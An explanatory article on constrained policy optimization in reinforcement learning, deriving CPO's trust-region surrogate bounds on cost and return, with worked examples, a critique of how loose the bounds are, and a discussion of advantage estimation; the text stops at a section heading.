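# Constrained policy optimization with trust-region surrogate bounds

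## The constrained problem and the idea of a trust region

Constrained policy optimization is a way of training agents in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. An ordinary agent aims only to collect as much reward as it can. A constrained agent also incurs costs, which the designer counts separately from the reward, and training must keep their expected total under a fixed limit. Trust-region methods change the agent's behaviour in small steps. Before each step, they use experience from the current behaviour to predict the reward and cost of a slightly different one, and they keep the step small enough for the prediction to hold.

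The family is named after its best-known algorithm, CPO. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) had in mind robots that learn while working around people. Their example is a factory arm that could damage itself, the plant or a nearby worker while learning to assemble a new product.

### The problem in symbols

Circle, one of their test tasks, is a convenient running example. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", earns reward for running around a circle of radius 10. The reward at each time step grows with the ant's speed around the centre and shrinks with its distance from the circle. A straight corridor 6 units wide runs through the middle, and each step outside it incurs a cost of 1. No walls mark the corridor's edges, so they affect the ant only through this cost. About four fifths of the circle lies outside the corridor, and there the best permitted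 path follows the corridor's straight edges instead.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes such a task by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each transition, and a distribution of starting states. For the ant, 32 numbers make up a state and 8 numbers an action. The agent's behaviour is a *policy*, written π, which assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for every action a. In the experiments a small neural network computes these probabilities. The *return* of a policy is its expected sum of rewards,

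J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The *cost return* J_C(π) is the same discounted sum with costs in place of rewards. A policy is *feasible* if J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the limit. If there are several costs, the policy has to meet every limit. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return.

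In the ant experiments, γ was 0.995, so a cost of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200. An ant that starts at a random point on the circle and runs around it at constant speed has a total of about 160. Achiam and colleagues set the limit at 10. They also made the cost stricter than a count of steps outside the corridor by adding, at each step, the predicted probability of leaving the corridor within the next 20 steps.

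The cost return is an average over many runs, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half its runs and 20 in the other half exactly meets a limit of 10. Limits on single states or on the worst runs require additional methods. For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy directly. A walking robot has far too many states for that, so the designer gradually improves a neural-network policy instead.

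Judging a possible improvement requires comparing actions. The *value* V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward under policy π, and Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The *advantage* of an action, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The *cost advantage* A_C^π is the same difference for cost. At the corridor's edge, a stride outward has a positive cost advantage and a turn inward has a negative one.

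The *discounted state distribution* d^π (the superscript sets it apart from the limit d) gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state, with early steps weighted more heavily:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) · [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …].

With a plain cost of 1 for each step outside the edges, the ant's cost return is 200 times the discounted share of time it spends outside. A limit of 10 therefore lets the ant spend up to 5 per cent of its discounted time there.

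### A limit instead of a penalty weight

Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could subtract a fixed weight w times the cost from the reward and train an ordinary agent on the result. Achiam and colleagues tried this on the ant with weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the ants maximized reward but incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 they kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward. CPO, which takes the cost limit as input and works out the weight itself, reached a trade-off between reward and cost.

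In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued from results like this that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right weight, so a designer can check a weight only by training with it. Even a weight that eventually produces a safe policy does nothing to hold the cost down during training, which matters if the robot is learning in the real world. They also argued that below some level, reducing the cost further no longer makes a system usefully safer. A designer can set a limit at that level, whereas a fixed weight keeps penalizing cost below it.

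Searching for a weight can take a lot of computation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits across deep learning, and one of their examples is a network that had to do without at least half of its parameters. Finding an acceptable weight by bisection took seven full training runs. Sometimes no weight works. Their simplest case is to minimize cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. But cos x + w sin x is concave on that interval, so its minimum is always at an end. For w below 1 it is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for w above 1 it is at 0, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a reinforcement-learning task with the same defect,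 where no weighted sum of the rewards induces the desired policy. Three trials are too few to tell whether the ant's task is of this kind or has a usable weight somewhere between 1 and 5.

Ramirez and colleagues argue for limits only where a requirement is non-negotiable, and accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better. They value limits partly for accountability. Anyone can check whether a trained policy stays within a limit of 10, and raising the limit to 20 is a visible decision. Lowering the penalty weight w from 5 to 4 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

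Ray and colleagues considered the objection that a limit only moves the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function. Reward functions that look correct can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, and so can cost functions. If the designer draws the ant's corridor in the wrong place, the ant will stay in the wrong corridor even if the limit is enforced perfectly. They replied that techniques for learning reward functions from human data can learn cost functions as well. They also conjectured that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over between tasks. For example, a robot that switches to assembling a different product may need a new reward function, but the cost for striking a human still applies. This is plausible, but it doesn't answer the core of the objection, because someone still has to get the cost function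 right. They supported the conjecture only with argument, and Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restated it two years later in nearly the same words.

Once there is a limit, training needs a way to enforce it. *Lagrangian methods* keep the penalty but adjust its weight as training goes on. They look for the policy that maximizes, and the multiplier ν ≥ 0 that minimizes, the expression

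J(π) − ν · (J_C(π) − d).

In practice the multiplier moves a little after each policy update:

ν ← max(0, ν + α · (J_C(π) − d)).

While the cost return exceeds the limit, ν rises and the cost weighs more heavily in the next update. When the cost return is below the limit, ν falls, but never below zero. The learning rate α controls how fast ν changes, and with α = 0 the method is a fixed penalty again. Achiam and colleagues used α = 0.01 in the Lagrangian method they compared with CPO. At that rate, if an ant's cost return is 20 and the limit is 10, ν rises by 0.1 per update and needs fifty updates to rise by 5. The theory guarantees a feasible policy only at convergence, so the policies before it may exceed the limit. On tasks like the one that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues constructed, classical methods of this type can miss the optimal policy because the adjusted objective is still a weighted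 sum.

### Keeping the next policy near the current one

A safer procedure would keep every policy along the way feasible. At each update it would look at candidates near the current policy, discard those whose cost return exceeds d, and take the best of the rest. But the cost return of a policy that has never run is unknown, and the only data available come from the current policy. Running the candidates to find out would defeat the purpose, since a bad one would do its damage during the test, and there are far too many to try them all.

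How far those data go is clear from an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for returns. For the cost of a new policy π′ it reads

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C^π(s, a)], with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′.

The new policy's extra cost is thus an average of the old policy's cost advantages over the states the new policy visits and the actions it chooses there. Both policies' action probabilities are available, so one can reweight the recorded actions to match the new policy. The states are harder to account for, because how often the new policy reaches each of them depends on dynamics the agent does not know. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues note in *Safe Policy Iteration* (2021) that estimating d^π′ separately for every candidate would be very demanding.

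Replacing d^π′ with d^π avoids this problem. The result is a *surrogate*, an estimate of the new policy's cost (or return) that uses only states visited by the current policy. It is correct to first order, meaning that as the policy change approaches zero, the error shrinks faster than the change. For large changes it can be badly wrong. Suppose the ant's current policy turns back just before the corridor's edge and a candidate policy turns a little later. The surrogate counts the extra cost of each late turn as if the ant had reached that point under the current policy. It ignores the fact that after one late turn the ant starts its next stride from further out, perhaps beyond the edge, where the current policy never went.

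Policies that choose similar actions visit similar states, so the surrogate is dependable close to the current policy. Two common measures of closeness are total variation and KL divergence. The *total variation* between two probability distributions p and q is half the sum of their absolute differences, ½ Σ|p − q|. The *KL divergence* is the expected logarithm of their ratio, Σ p log(p/q). It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes it. For example, if the current policy chooses each of two actions half of the time in some state and the new policy splits them 60 to 40, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is about 0.02.

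The *trust region* of radius δ is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states the current policy visits, is at most δ. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01. In the two-action example, a policy that changed by the same amount in every state could move from 50:50 to at most about 57:43. Inside the region, a worst-case bound limits how far the true cost can exceed the surrogate.

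This construction took fifteen years to develop. Kakade and Langford considered only mixtures, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and a greedier one with probability α, and they proved a lower bound on the improvement that depends on α. In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) used a bound of this sort to choose policies. Each iteration takes the policy that maximizes the bound, and the algorithm stops when none improves on the current one. Mixtures are impractical for neural networks, so Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extended the guarantee to general stochastic policies in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Their bound subtracts a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence in any state, but the coefficient given by the theory would have made the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the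 average divergence to a fixed radius, a choice they called a heuristic. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later offered a justification, with a bound that uses the average divergence. Achiam and colleagues then proved a similar bound that holds for costs as well as rewards, and built CPO on it.

At each update, CPO searches the trust region for the policy with the highest surrogate return among those whose surrogate cost is at most d. Solving this problem also produces a new multiplier for the cost limit, set so that the new policy meets the limit according to that update's estimates. Lagrangian methods instead carry their multiplier over from one update to the next, so it still reflects the costs of earlier policies after the policy has changed.

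## Bounding the change in return and cost before the step is taken

CPO uses a surrogate cost to choose its next policy, so the policy's safety depends on the surrogate's accuracy. A task with two decisions is enough to show how the surrogate becomes inaccurate.

In state 1, the agent takes a risky action with probability p and moves to state 2. Otherwise the run ends at no cost. In state 2, it takes a second risky action with probability q, at a cost of 100, and the run ends either way. The cost comes one step after the start, so with γ = 0.99 the cost return is 0.99 · 100 · pq = 99pq.

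Suppose p and q are both 0.1 under the current policy, for a cost return of 0.99, and a candidate policy raises both to 0.3. The surrogate adds up the effects of the two changes, each calculated as if the other had not happened:

- Raising p sends another 20 per cent of runs into state 2, where the current policy has an expected cost of 10. That adds 0.2 · 0.99 · 10 = 1.98.
- Raising q adds 20 to the expected cost in state 2. The surrogate counts this only for the 10 per cent of runs that reach state 2 under the current policy, which adds 0.1 · 0.99 · 20 = 1.98.

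The surrogate cost is therefore 0.99 + 1.98 + 1.98 = 4.95, but the true cost is 99 · 0.3 · 0.3 = 8.91. The surrogate omits the product of the two changes, 99 · 0.2 · 0.2 = 3.96, which arises because more runs reach state 2 and those extra runs also face the higher risk there. With a cost limit of 5, the candidate would pass the surrogate test even though its true cost exceeds the limit.

The surrogate is much more accurate for a shorter step. If p and q rise only to about 0.142, the surrogate cost is 1.83 and the true cost is 2.01. This step is about a fifth as long as the step to 0.3, and its error is about a twentieth as large because the error is a product of two changes. The shorter step has a KL divergence of about 0.009 in each state, which is within CPO's radius of 0.01. The step to 0.3 has a divergence of about 0.15.

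### Deriving the bound

In a real task nobody can calculate the missing term, so the theory looks for a ceiling on it. The starting point is the identity of Kakade and Langford, which has a short proof. Let V_C be the current policy's cost value function, and at each step of a run under the new policy π′ write down

Cₜ + γV_C(sₜ₊₁) − V_C(sₜ).

Multiply each of these by γᵗ and add them up. Every value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is the run's total discounted cost minus V_C(s₀), and its average over runs is J_C(π′) − J_C(π), because both policies start from the same distribution of states. For a given state and action, the expected value of the expression is the cost advantage A_C^π(s, a). Grouping the steps by state gives

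J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d^π′(s) · g(s), where g(s) = Σₐ π′(a|s) · A_C^π(s, a).

Here g(s) is the rise in expected cost if the agent, in state s, takes one action from the new policy and then returns to the old one. It is zero wherever the two policies agree.

The surrogate uses d^π(s) in place of d^π′(s), so its error is exactly

1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ (d^π′(s) − d^π(s)) · g(s).

By Hölder's inequality, a sum of products is at most the summed absolute values of one factor times the largest absolute value of the other. Write ε_C for the largest absolute value of g(s) in any state, and ‖d^π′ − d^π‖₁ for the sum over all states of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The error is then at most

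1/(1 − γ) · ‖d^π′ − d^π‖₁ · ε_C.

Hölder's inequality also has versions that measure the two factors differently, and Achiam and colleagues suggested that these might lead to useful new bounds.

The shift in the state distribution is still unknown, because it depends on where the new policy goes. The next step replaces it with something the current policy's data can supply, namely how differently the two policies act in the states the current policy visits. A discounted state distribution satisfies

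d^π = (1 − γ)μ + γP_π d^π,

where μ is the distribution of starting states and P_π carries a distribution of states one step forward under π. Subtracting this equation from the same equation for π′ gives

d^π′ − d^π = γP_π′(d^π′ − d^π) + γ(P_π′ − P_π)d^π.

Carrying two distributions forward under the same policy can bring them closer together but never drives them further apart, so the size of the first term on the right is at most γ‖d^π′ − d^π‖₁. The other term is the shift that one step of the new policy causes from the old policy's states. Its size is at most 2γ times the average total variation between the two policies' action probabilities. Collecting terms gives

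‖d^π′ − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[TV(s)], with s drawn from d^π.

Achiam and colleagues proved this lemma with matrix inverses and believed it to be new. Putting it into the bound on the error produces their main result. For cost it is a ceiling,

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C^π(s, a)] + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(s)],

and for return it is a floor,

J(π′) ≥ J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, a)] − 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(s)].

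In both lines s comes from d^π and a from π′, and ε is the counterpart of ε_C for reward.

Trust regions limit KL divergence, so two more inequalities are needed to bound total variation. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation in each state by √(KL/2). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is no more than the square root of the average. Together they give E[TV(s)] ≤ √(δ/2) for every policy in a trust region of radius δ.

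CPO's update chooses a policy whose surrogate cost is at most d. The true cost of that policy therefore satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)².

The return can fall by at most √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)² in one update. The current policy is a candidate with a surrogate gain of zero, so the policy that CPO picks has a surrogate gain of at least zero. This argument works only if the current policy meets the cost limit, since otherwise it is not a candidate.

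Cost violations do not add up over many updates, because the upper bound on cost is relative to the fixed limit d and each update starts from a new measurement of the current cost. The lower bound on return, however, is relative to the previous policy, so the theory does not rule out a series of small losses.

### Average and maximum divergence

The bound that Schulman and colleagues proved for TRPO has a penalty of

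4γ · A_max · TV_max²/(1 − γ)²,

where TV_max is the largest total variation in any state and A_max the largest absolute advantage of any action. It follows from the newer bound. In any state, the expected advantage under the new policy is at most 2 · TV_max · A_max, and the average total variation is at most TV_max. Substituting both into the newer penalty gives the older one, so the older bound is never the tighter of the two.

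The substitution also explains why the factor √(2δ) alone is a misleading guide to how the worst case usually varies with step length. ε_C normally shrinks with the step, so the product √(2δ)·ε_C falls roughly with the square of the step's length, as the error did in the two-decision task.

The change from maximum to average matters because TRPO and CPO both limit the average divergence, which can be small even when the maximum is large. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* with a single rare state. If the KL divergence is 1 in a state that the agent visits with probability p and 0 everywhere else, the maximum is 1 however small p is, while the average is p. Suppose an update completely changes what the ant does when it lies on its back, which almost never happens. The TRPO bound penalizes the change as if the ant behaved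 that differently in every state, while the newer bound weights it by how often the ant is on its back. The improvement is partial because ε_C is still a maximum over all states, including ones the agent has never visited.

### The bound at CPO's settings

At the settings of the ant experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε_C is

√0.02 · 0.995/0.005² ≈ 5,600.

With a cost of at most 1 per step, the cost return cannot exceed 200, so no policy can go over the ant's limit of 10 by more than 190. The guarantee is therefore uninformative unless ε_C is below 190/5,600, or about 0.034. This condition is hard to meet. If one bad stride at the edge of the corridor puts the ant outside for ten steps, the new policy breaks the condition by making that stride about a third of a percentage point more likely.

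The summed absolute difference between two probability distributions can never exceed 2, but the lemma's bound on it at these settings is 28. Capping it at 2 reduces the worst-case violation from 5,600 · ε_C to 400 · ε_C. With ε_C = 0.1, the worst case is still a violation of 40 on a limit of 10.

A useful guarantee requires a much smaller radius δ. With ε_C = 0.1, guaranteeing a violation of at most 1 requires a δ of about 3 · 10⁻⁸, roughly 300,000 times smaller than CPO's. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could then shift the split to about 50.01:49.99 in one step, compared with 57:43 under CPO's radius. This calculation holds ε_C fixed. If ε_C were 0.1 at CPO's radius and shrank in proportion to the step, a δ of about 2 · 10⁻⁵ would be enough, still more than 500 times smaller than CPO's.

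A lower discount factor would also tighten the bound. At γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ε_C is about 13. But the agent would then give little weight to costs more than about twenty steps ahead, so this discount factor is a poor choice for keeping a walking robot safe.

### Long horizons

The two-decision task makes it possible to see where the bound loses so much. For the step from 0.1 to 0.3, ε_C is 20, the rise in expected cost in state 2. State 1 has a discounted weight of 0.01 and state 2 a weight of about 0.001. The remaining weight belongs to runs that have ended, where there is nothing left to choose. The average total variation is therefore only 0.0022, yet the bound on the error is

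2 · 0.99 · 20/0.01² · 0.0022 ≈ 870.

The true error is 3.96. Hölder's inequality overestimates it by a factor of 2, and the lemma on the state distribution adds a further factor of 110. The lemma allows for a run diverted by the new policy to stay off course indefinitely, which amounts to about 100 steps with γ = 0.99, but here the effect lasts for only one step.

In *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, Dai and Gluzman (2021) replaced 1/(1 − γ) in the lemma with an *ergodicity coefficient*, which measures how long a difference between two starting points persists under the new policy. For the two-decision task, the coefficient is about 1.3 instead of 100, and the bound on the error drops from 870 to about 11. They also proved that no smaller coefficient would work in general at this step. However, the coefficient depends on the transition probabilities under each candidate policy,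 which are unknown for an agent like the ant.

The penalty in the older bounds grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but in experiments TRPO and related methods perform best with γ close to 1. This mismatch motivated the refined bound, which remains finite at γ = 1, where it applies to long-run averages. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) bases an average-cost variant of CPO on a bound that likewise depends on how the agent's movement between states mixes over time.

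Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have recently re-examined the same bound. In that setting the state is the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, a word or part of one. The reward usually comes only at the end of the answer, so there is no discounting. With γ = 1, as Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the bound is undefined. They derived a version for answers of at most T tokens, in which the surrogate's error is at most

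2 · R_max · T(T − 1) · TV_max²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. Without discounting, the two-decision task has T = 2 and a true error of 4, and this bound gives 16. They also wrote out the error exactly. It is a sum in which the change at each token multiplies the combined change at all later tokens, a longer version of the product that the surrogate missed in the two-decision task.

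For long answers, the bound is as uninformative as CPO's. Li, Liu and colleagues considered answers of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token, and calculated that the bound allows an error of up to 1,677 when the largest reward is 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with additional information about total variation. At these settings even 4.1 exceeds the range of the reward, although they present their method as giving the first usable guarantees for answers this long.

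In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the fact that the error depends on token position. A change at one token can disturb every token after it, so they keep early tokens closer to the old policy than late ones. They also limit the average divergence accumulated so far. CPO's trust region instead averages the divergence over states, regardless of how many steps remain after each.

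Keeping each new policy close to the previous one may be sound even where the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. Training collapsed with two methods that had no trust region, despite very low learning rates, but stayed stable with a limit on divergence from the policy that had generated the data. These experiments had a reward but no cost limit, so they support using trust regions to keep training stable but are not evidence that trust regions keep costs under a limit.

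### The update with a full guarantee

Achiam and colleagues also described an update that needs no allowance for violations. It builds the worst-case error into the problem itself. Write D(π) for the average KL divergence of a candidate π from the current policy π_k. The next policy is the one that maximizes

E[A^{π_k}(s, a)] − κ · √D(π)

among the policies that satisfy

J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C^{π_k}(s, a)] + κ_C · √D(π) ≤ d.

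The bounds above give the coefficients κ = √2 · γ · ε/(1 − γ) and κ_C = √2 · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)². The left side of the constraint is then an upper bound on the candidate's true cost, so every policy that satisfies the constraint meets the limit. The objective is a lower bound on the improvement in return (multiplied by 1 − γ). It is zero for the current policy, so the best candidate cannot have a lower return than the current policy does. If the first policy is feasible, the update always has a solution, because the current policy satisfies the constraint at every step.

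The large coefficients are a problem. At γ = 0.995, κ_C is about 56,000 · ε_C. If an ant has a cost return of 9, a limit of 10 and ε_C = 0.1, and its surrogate cost does not change, the penalty equals the remaining margin of 1 once the average KL divergence reaches 3 · 10⁻⁸. An ant already at the limit can move only in directions in which the surrogate cost falls faster than the penalty grows. Ants would usually be at the limit, because a constrained agent that earns more reward by incurring more cost ends up there.

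The penalty on return can prevent any policy update. Since ε depends on the candidate policy, a designer might choose one value of κ large enough for all candidates, which means setting ε to A_max. Before division by 1 − γ, the surrogate gain is at most 2 · A_max times the average total variation, and the penalty is at least 2γ/(1 − γ) · A_max times the same average. For any γ above one half, the penalty is larger than the gain, so the best update leaves the policy unchanged.

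Schulman and colleagues derived a version of the bound for TRPO in which the penalty grows with the square of the change in policy. With this penalty the policy does change, but very little. Suppose that in every state the current policy chooses equally between two actions with advantages of +1 and −1, and that the update moves an amount of probability x from the worse action to the better one. At γ = 0.995, the surrogate gain is 400x and the penalty is about 318,000x². The gain exceeds the penalty by the most when x is about 0.0006, so the new policy splits its choices 50.06 to 49.94. CPO's radius would allow a change more than a hundred times as large.

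*Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the region to which TRPO's guarantee confines an update. The region's radius in total variation is (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is again 0.0006 at γ = 0.995. At γ = 1 the radius is zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change to the policy.

CPO therefore drops both penalties and limits the average KL divergence to a fixed δ. This allows steps of a practical size but gives up the guarantees that return never falls and that every policy meets the cost limit. Only the two worst-case bounds derived earlier remain. Achiam and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The cost bound is correct, but at their settings it allows violations far larger than the limit itself, so it cannot show that the policies stay near the limit. The better argument for CPO is that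 the surrogate is accurate to first order and that typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. In the two-decision task, a step within CPO's radius had an error of 0.18 on a true cost of 2.01. The errors on a walking robot have to be measured by experiment.

### What the guarantee assumes

Even the worst-case bound applies to an idealized update, computed from the agent's exact current cost return and the exact average advantages of every candidate policy. In practice, the agent estimates these quantities from a limited batch of experience using a critic, a learned network that predicts future reward or cost.

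The bound holds even when the critic is inaccurate. Achiam and colleagues proved their theorem for any function f in place of the value function, with the advantage replaced by the one-step quantity C + γf(s′) − f(s), where s′ is the next state. If f were the value function of the new policy, ε_C would be zero and the estimate exact, but finding that function for every candidate policy would take too much computation. With a poor critic, ε_C includes the critic's own errors and no longer shrinks to zero as the step gets shorter. The bound also applies to true averages, and averages over a sampled batch can differ from them.

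The guarantee also assumes that the agent solves the update problem exactly. CPO solves a simplified version that uses linear approximations of return and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, then checks the result against its estimates.

Finally, the ceiling of d plus a worst-case error applies only if the update problem has a solution. If the current policy is well over the limit, the trust region may contain no policy with a surrogate cost of d or less. CPO then takes a recovery step, which the ceiling does not cover.

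## Estimating the quantities of the step from a batch of experience

Before each update, the agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps and records every state, action, reward and cost. For the ant circle task, Achiam and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps, or about 200 runs of 500 steps each. CPO estimates everything it needs for the update from this batch, and the agent then collects a new batch with the updated policy.

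The adjustable numbers in the policy network, its *parameters*, form a vector θ. The ant's network has about 4,500 of them. Write x for the change in θ that the update makes. With CPO's linear and quadratic approximations, the update problem becomes

maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The batch has to supply four quantities:

- g, the reward gradient, gives the rate at which the surrogate return rises with each parameter.
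- b, the cost gradient, gives the same rates for the surrogate cost.
- c = J_C(π) − d, the cost gap, is positive when the current policy is over the limit.
- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average KL divergence at the current policy. The divergence has its minimum of zero there, so its first derivatives vanish and H supplies the leading term.

An error in the scale of g leaves the solution x unchanged, because only the direction of g matters. But if the estimate of b is ten times too large, x changes unless c is too large by the same factor.

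### Gradients from recorded actions

The surrogate reweights the recorded actions to match a new policy. The weight, called an *importance ratio*, is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the current one:

E[A^π(s, a)] with a from π′ = E[π′(a|s)/π(a|s) · A^π(s, a)] with a from π.

In the two-decision task, raising the probability of a risky action from 0.1 to 0.3 gives every recorded risky action a ratio of 3 and every recorded safe action a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. When the new policy is far from the current one, a few actions with very large ratios can dominate the average. The trust region keeps most ratios close to 1.

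At the current policy every ratio equals 1, and the derivative of the ratio is the derivative of log π(a|s). The two gradients are therefore

g = 1/(1 − γ) · E[∇log π(a|s) · A^π(s, a)] and b = 1/(1 − γ) · E[∇log π(a|s) · A_C^π(s, a)].

A program can omit the factor 1/(1 − γ) from g without changing the step. If it omits the factor from b, it must also divide c by that factor, which is 200 at γ = 0.995.

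### Estimating advantages with a critic

The batch records costs but not cost advantages. To estimate these, CPO trains one critic for cost, V_C, and another for reward. At each recorded step, the critic's one-step error is

eₜ = Cₜ + γV_C(sₜ₊₁) − V_C(sₜ).

A positive error means that the step turned out worse than the critic predicted. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the method of *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the errors from step t onward with shrinking weights:

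Âₜ = eₜ + γβ · eₜ₊₁ + (γβ)² · eₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter β lies between 0 and 1. Most authors write it as λ, but here λ also stands for the multiplier on the trust-region constraint. With β = 0, the estimate is the single error eₜ and relies on the critic for everything after the next state. With β = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed discounted cost minus V_C(sₜ).

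The two-decision task shows the strengths of both extremes. With both probabilities at 0.1, the true cost values are 0.99 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, so the first risky action has a cost advantage of 0.99 · 10 − 0.99 = 8.91. With a perfect critic, β = 0 gives an estimate of 8.91 every time. Setting β = 1 gives 98.01 in the 10% of cases where the second risky action follows and −0.99 in the rest, so its estimates average 8.91 only over many runs.

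If the critic is untrained and outputs 0 everywhere, setting β = 0 gives the first risky action an estimate of 0, the same as the safe one, so nothing in b discourages it. With β = 1, the risky action's estimate averages 9.9 and the safe action's averages 0, which matches the true difference between them. A low β therefore works well when the critic is accurate, while a high β limits the error from a bad critic but makes the estimates noisier.

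### The parameter for cost

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, δ = 0.01 and a reward parameter of β = 0.95 in all their experiments. They found that using a separate parameter for cost, β_C, worked best. Besides the circle tasks, they used "gather" tasks, in which the agent earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost for each bomb it touches.

| Task | Steps per batch | Steps per run | Runs per batch (approx.) | Cost limit | β_C |
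|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50,000 | 50–65 | 770–1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Point-Gather | 50,000 | 15 | 3,300 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ant-Circle | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Ant-Gather | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |

For the point robot, a simple mass moving in a plane, the value of β_C made no difference. For the ant and the humanoid, it had to be below 1, because with β_C = 1 the estimated cost gradient was much too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps. In a search over 0.5, 0.92 and 1, 0.5 worked best, although 0.92 was nearly as good.

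The GAE weights sum to 1/(1 − γβ), which is roughly the number of steps of recorded experience that enter each estimate. At γ = 0.995, this is 2 steps for β = 0.5, 12 for β = 0.92, 18 for β = 0.95 and 200 for β = 1, which may explain why β = 0.92 behaved more like 0.5 than like 1.

Noise is a likely cause of the overestimate. Random errors in a gradient's components average to zero, but they still make the gradient longer. Suppose the true cost gradient has length 1 and each of its 4,500 components carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The noise alone has a length of about 2, so the estimated gradient has a length of about 2.2. If the policy is over its cost limit, the correction is then too small, because part of the predicted fall in cost comes from noise.

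The paper links the problem to robots with more dimensions, but those robots also had much longer runs. A point robot's run lasted at most 65 steps, so even with β_C = 1 the estimate could not sum hundreds of noisy errors. The experiments do not separate the effect of dimension from that of run length.

Cost shaping may also have helped the low value work in the circle tasks. The shaped cost included a prediction of trouble within the next 20 steps, so an estimate based on two steps could still reflect more distant danger. Shaping cannot be the whole explanation, because Ant-Gather also used 0.5 and gave the prediction a weight of only 0.01. The finding is better treated as a reason to avoid β_C = 1 on long runs than as a general recommendation of 0.5, because it rests on only three trial values. FSRL, a public code library for safe reinforcement learning, uses a default of 0.95 for both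 reward and cost.

### Surrogate bounds with GAE

CPO's bounds hold for the one-step errors of any critic, so they cover GAE with β = 0 but not the longer sums that CPO uses in practice. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) closed this gap in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*. In their upper bound on cost, the GAE estimate replaces the cost advantage, and the allowance for error becomes

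2γ̃ · (γβ(|S| − 1) + 1) · ε_C / ((1 − γ̃)² · (1 − γβ)) · E[TV(s)], where γ̃ = γ(1 − β)/(1 − γβ).

Here |S| is the number of states, and the average over states uses a modified distribution that depends on β. At β = 0, γ̃ equals γ and the expression reduces to the allowance in CPO's bound.

Yang and colleagues present the result as a partial explanation of why constrained methods with GAE work well, but the factor |S| weakens that argument. At γ = 0.995 and β = 0.95, with equal values of ε_C and of the average total variation, the new allowance exceeds CPO's once the task has more than about 21 states. The ant's states are continuous, so |S| is infinite. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for robots like the ant, and the evidence for using GAE on them is experimental.

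### Products with the Hessian

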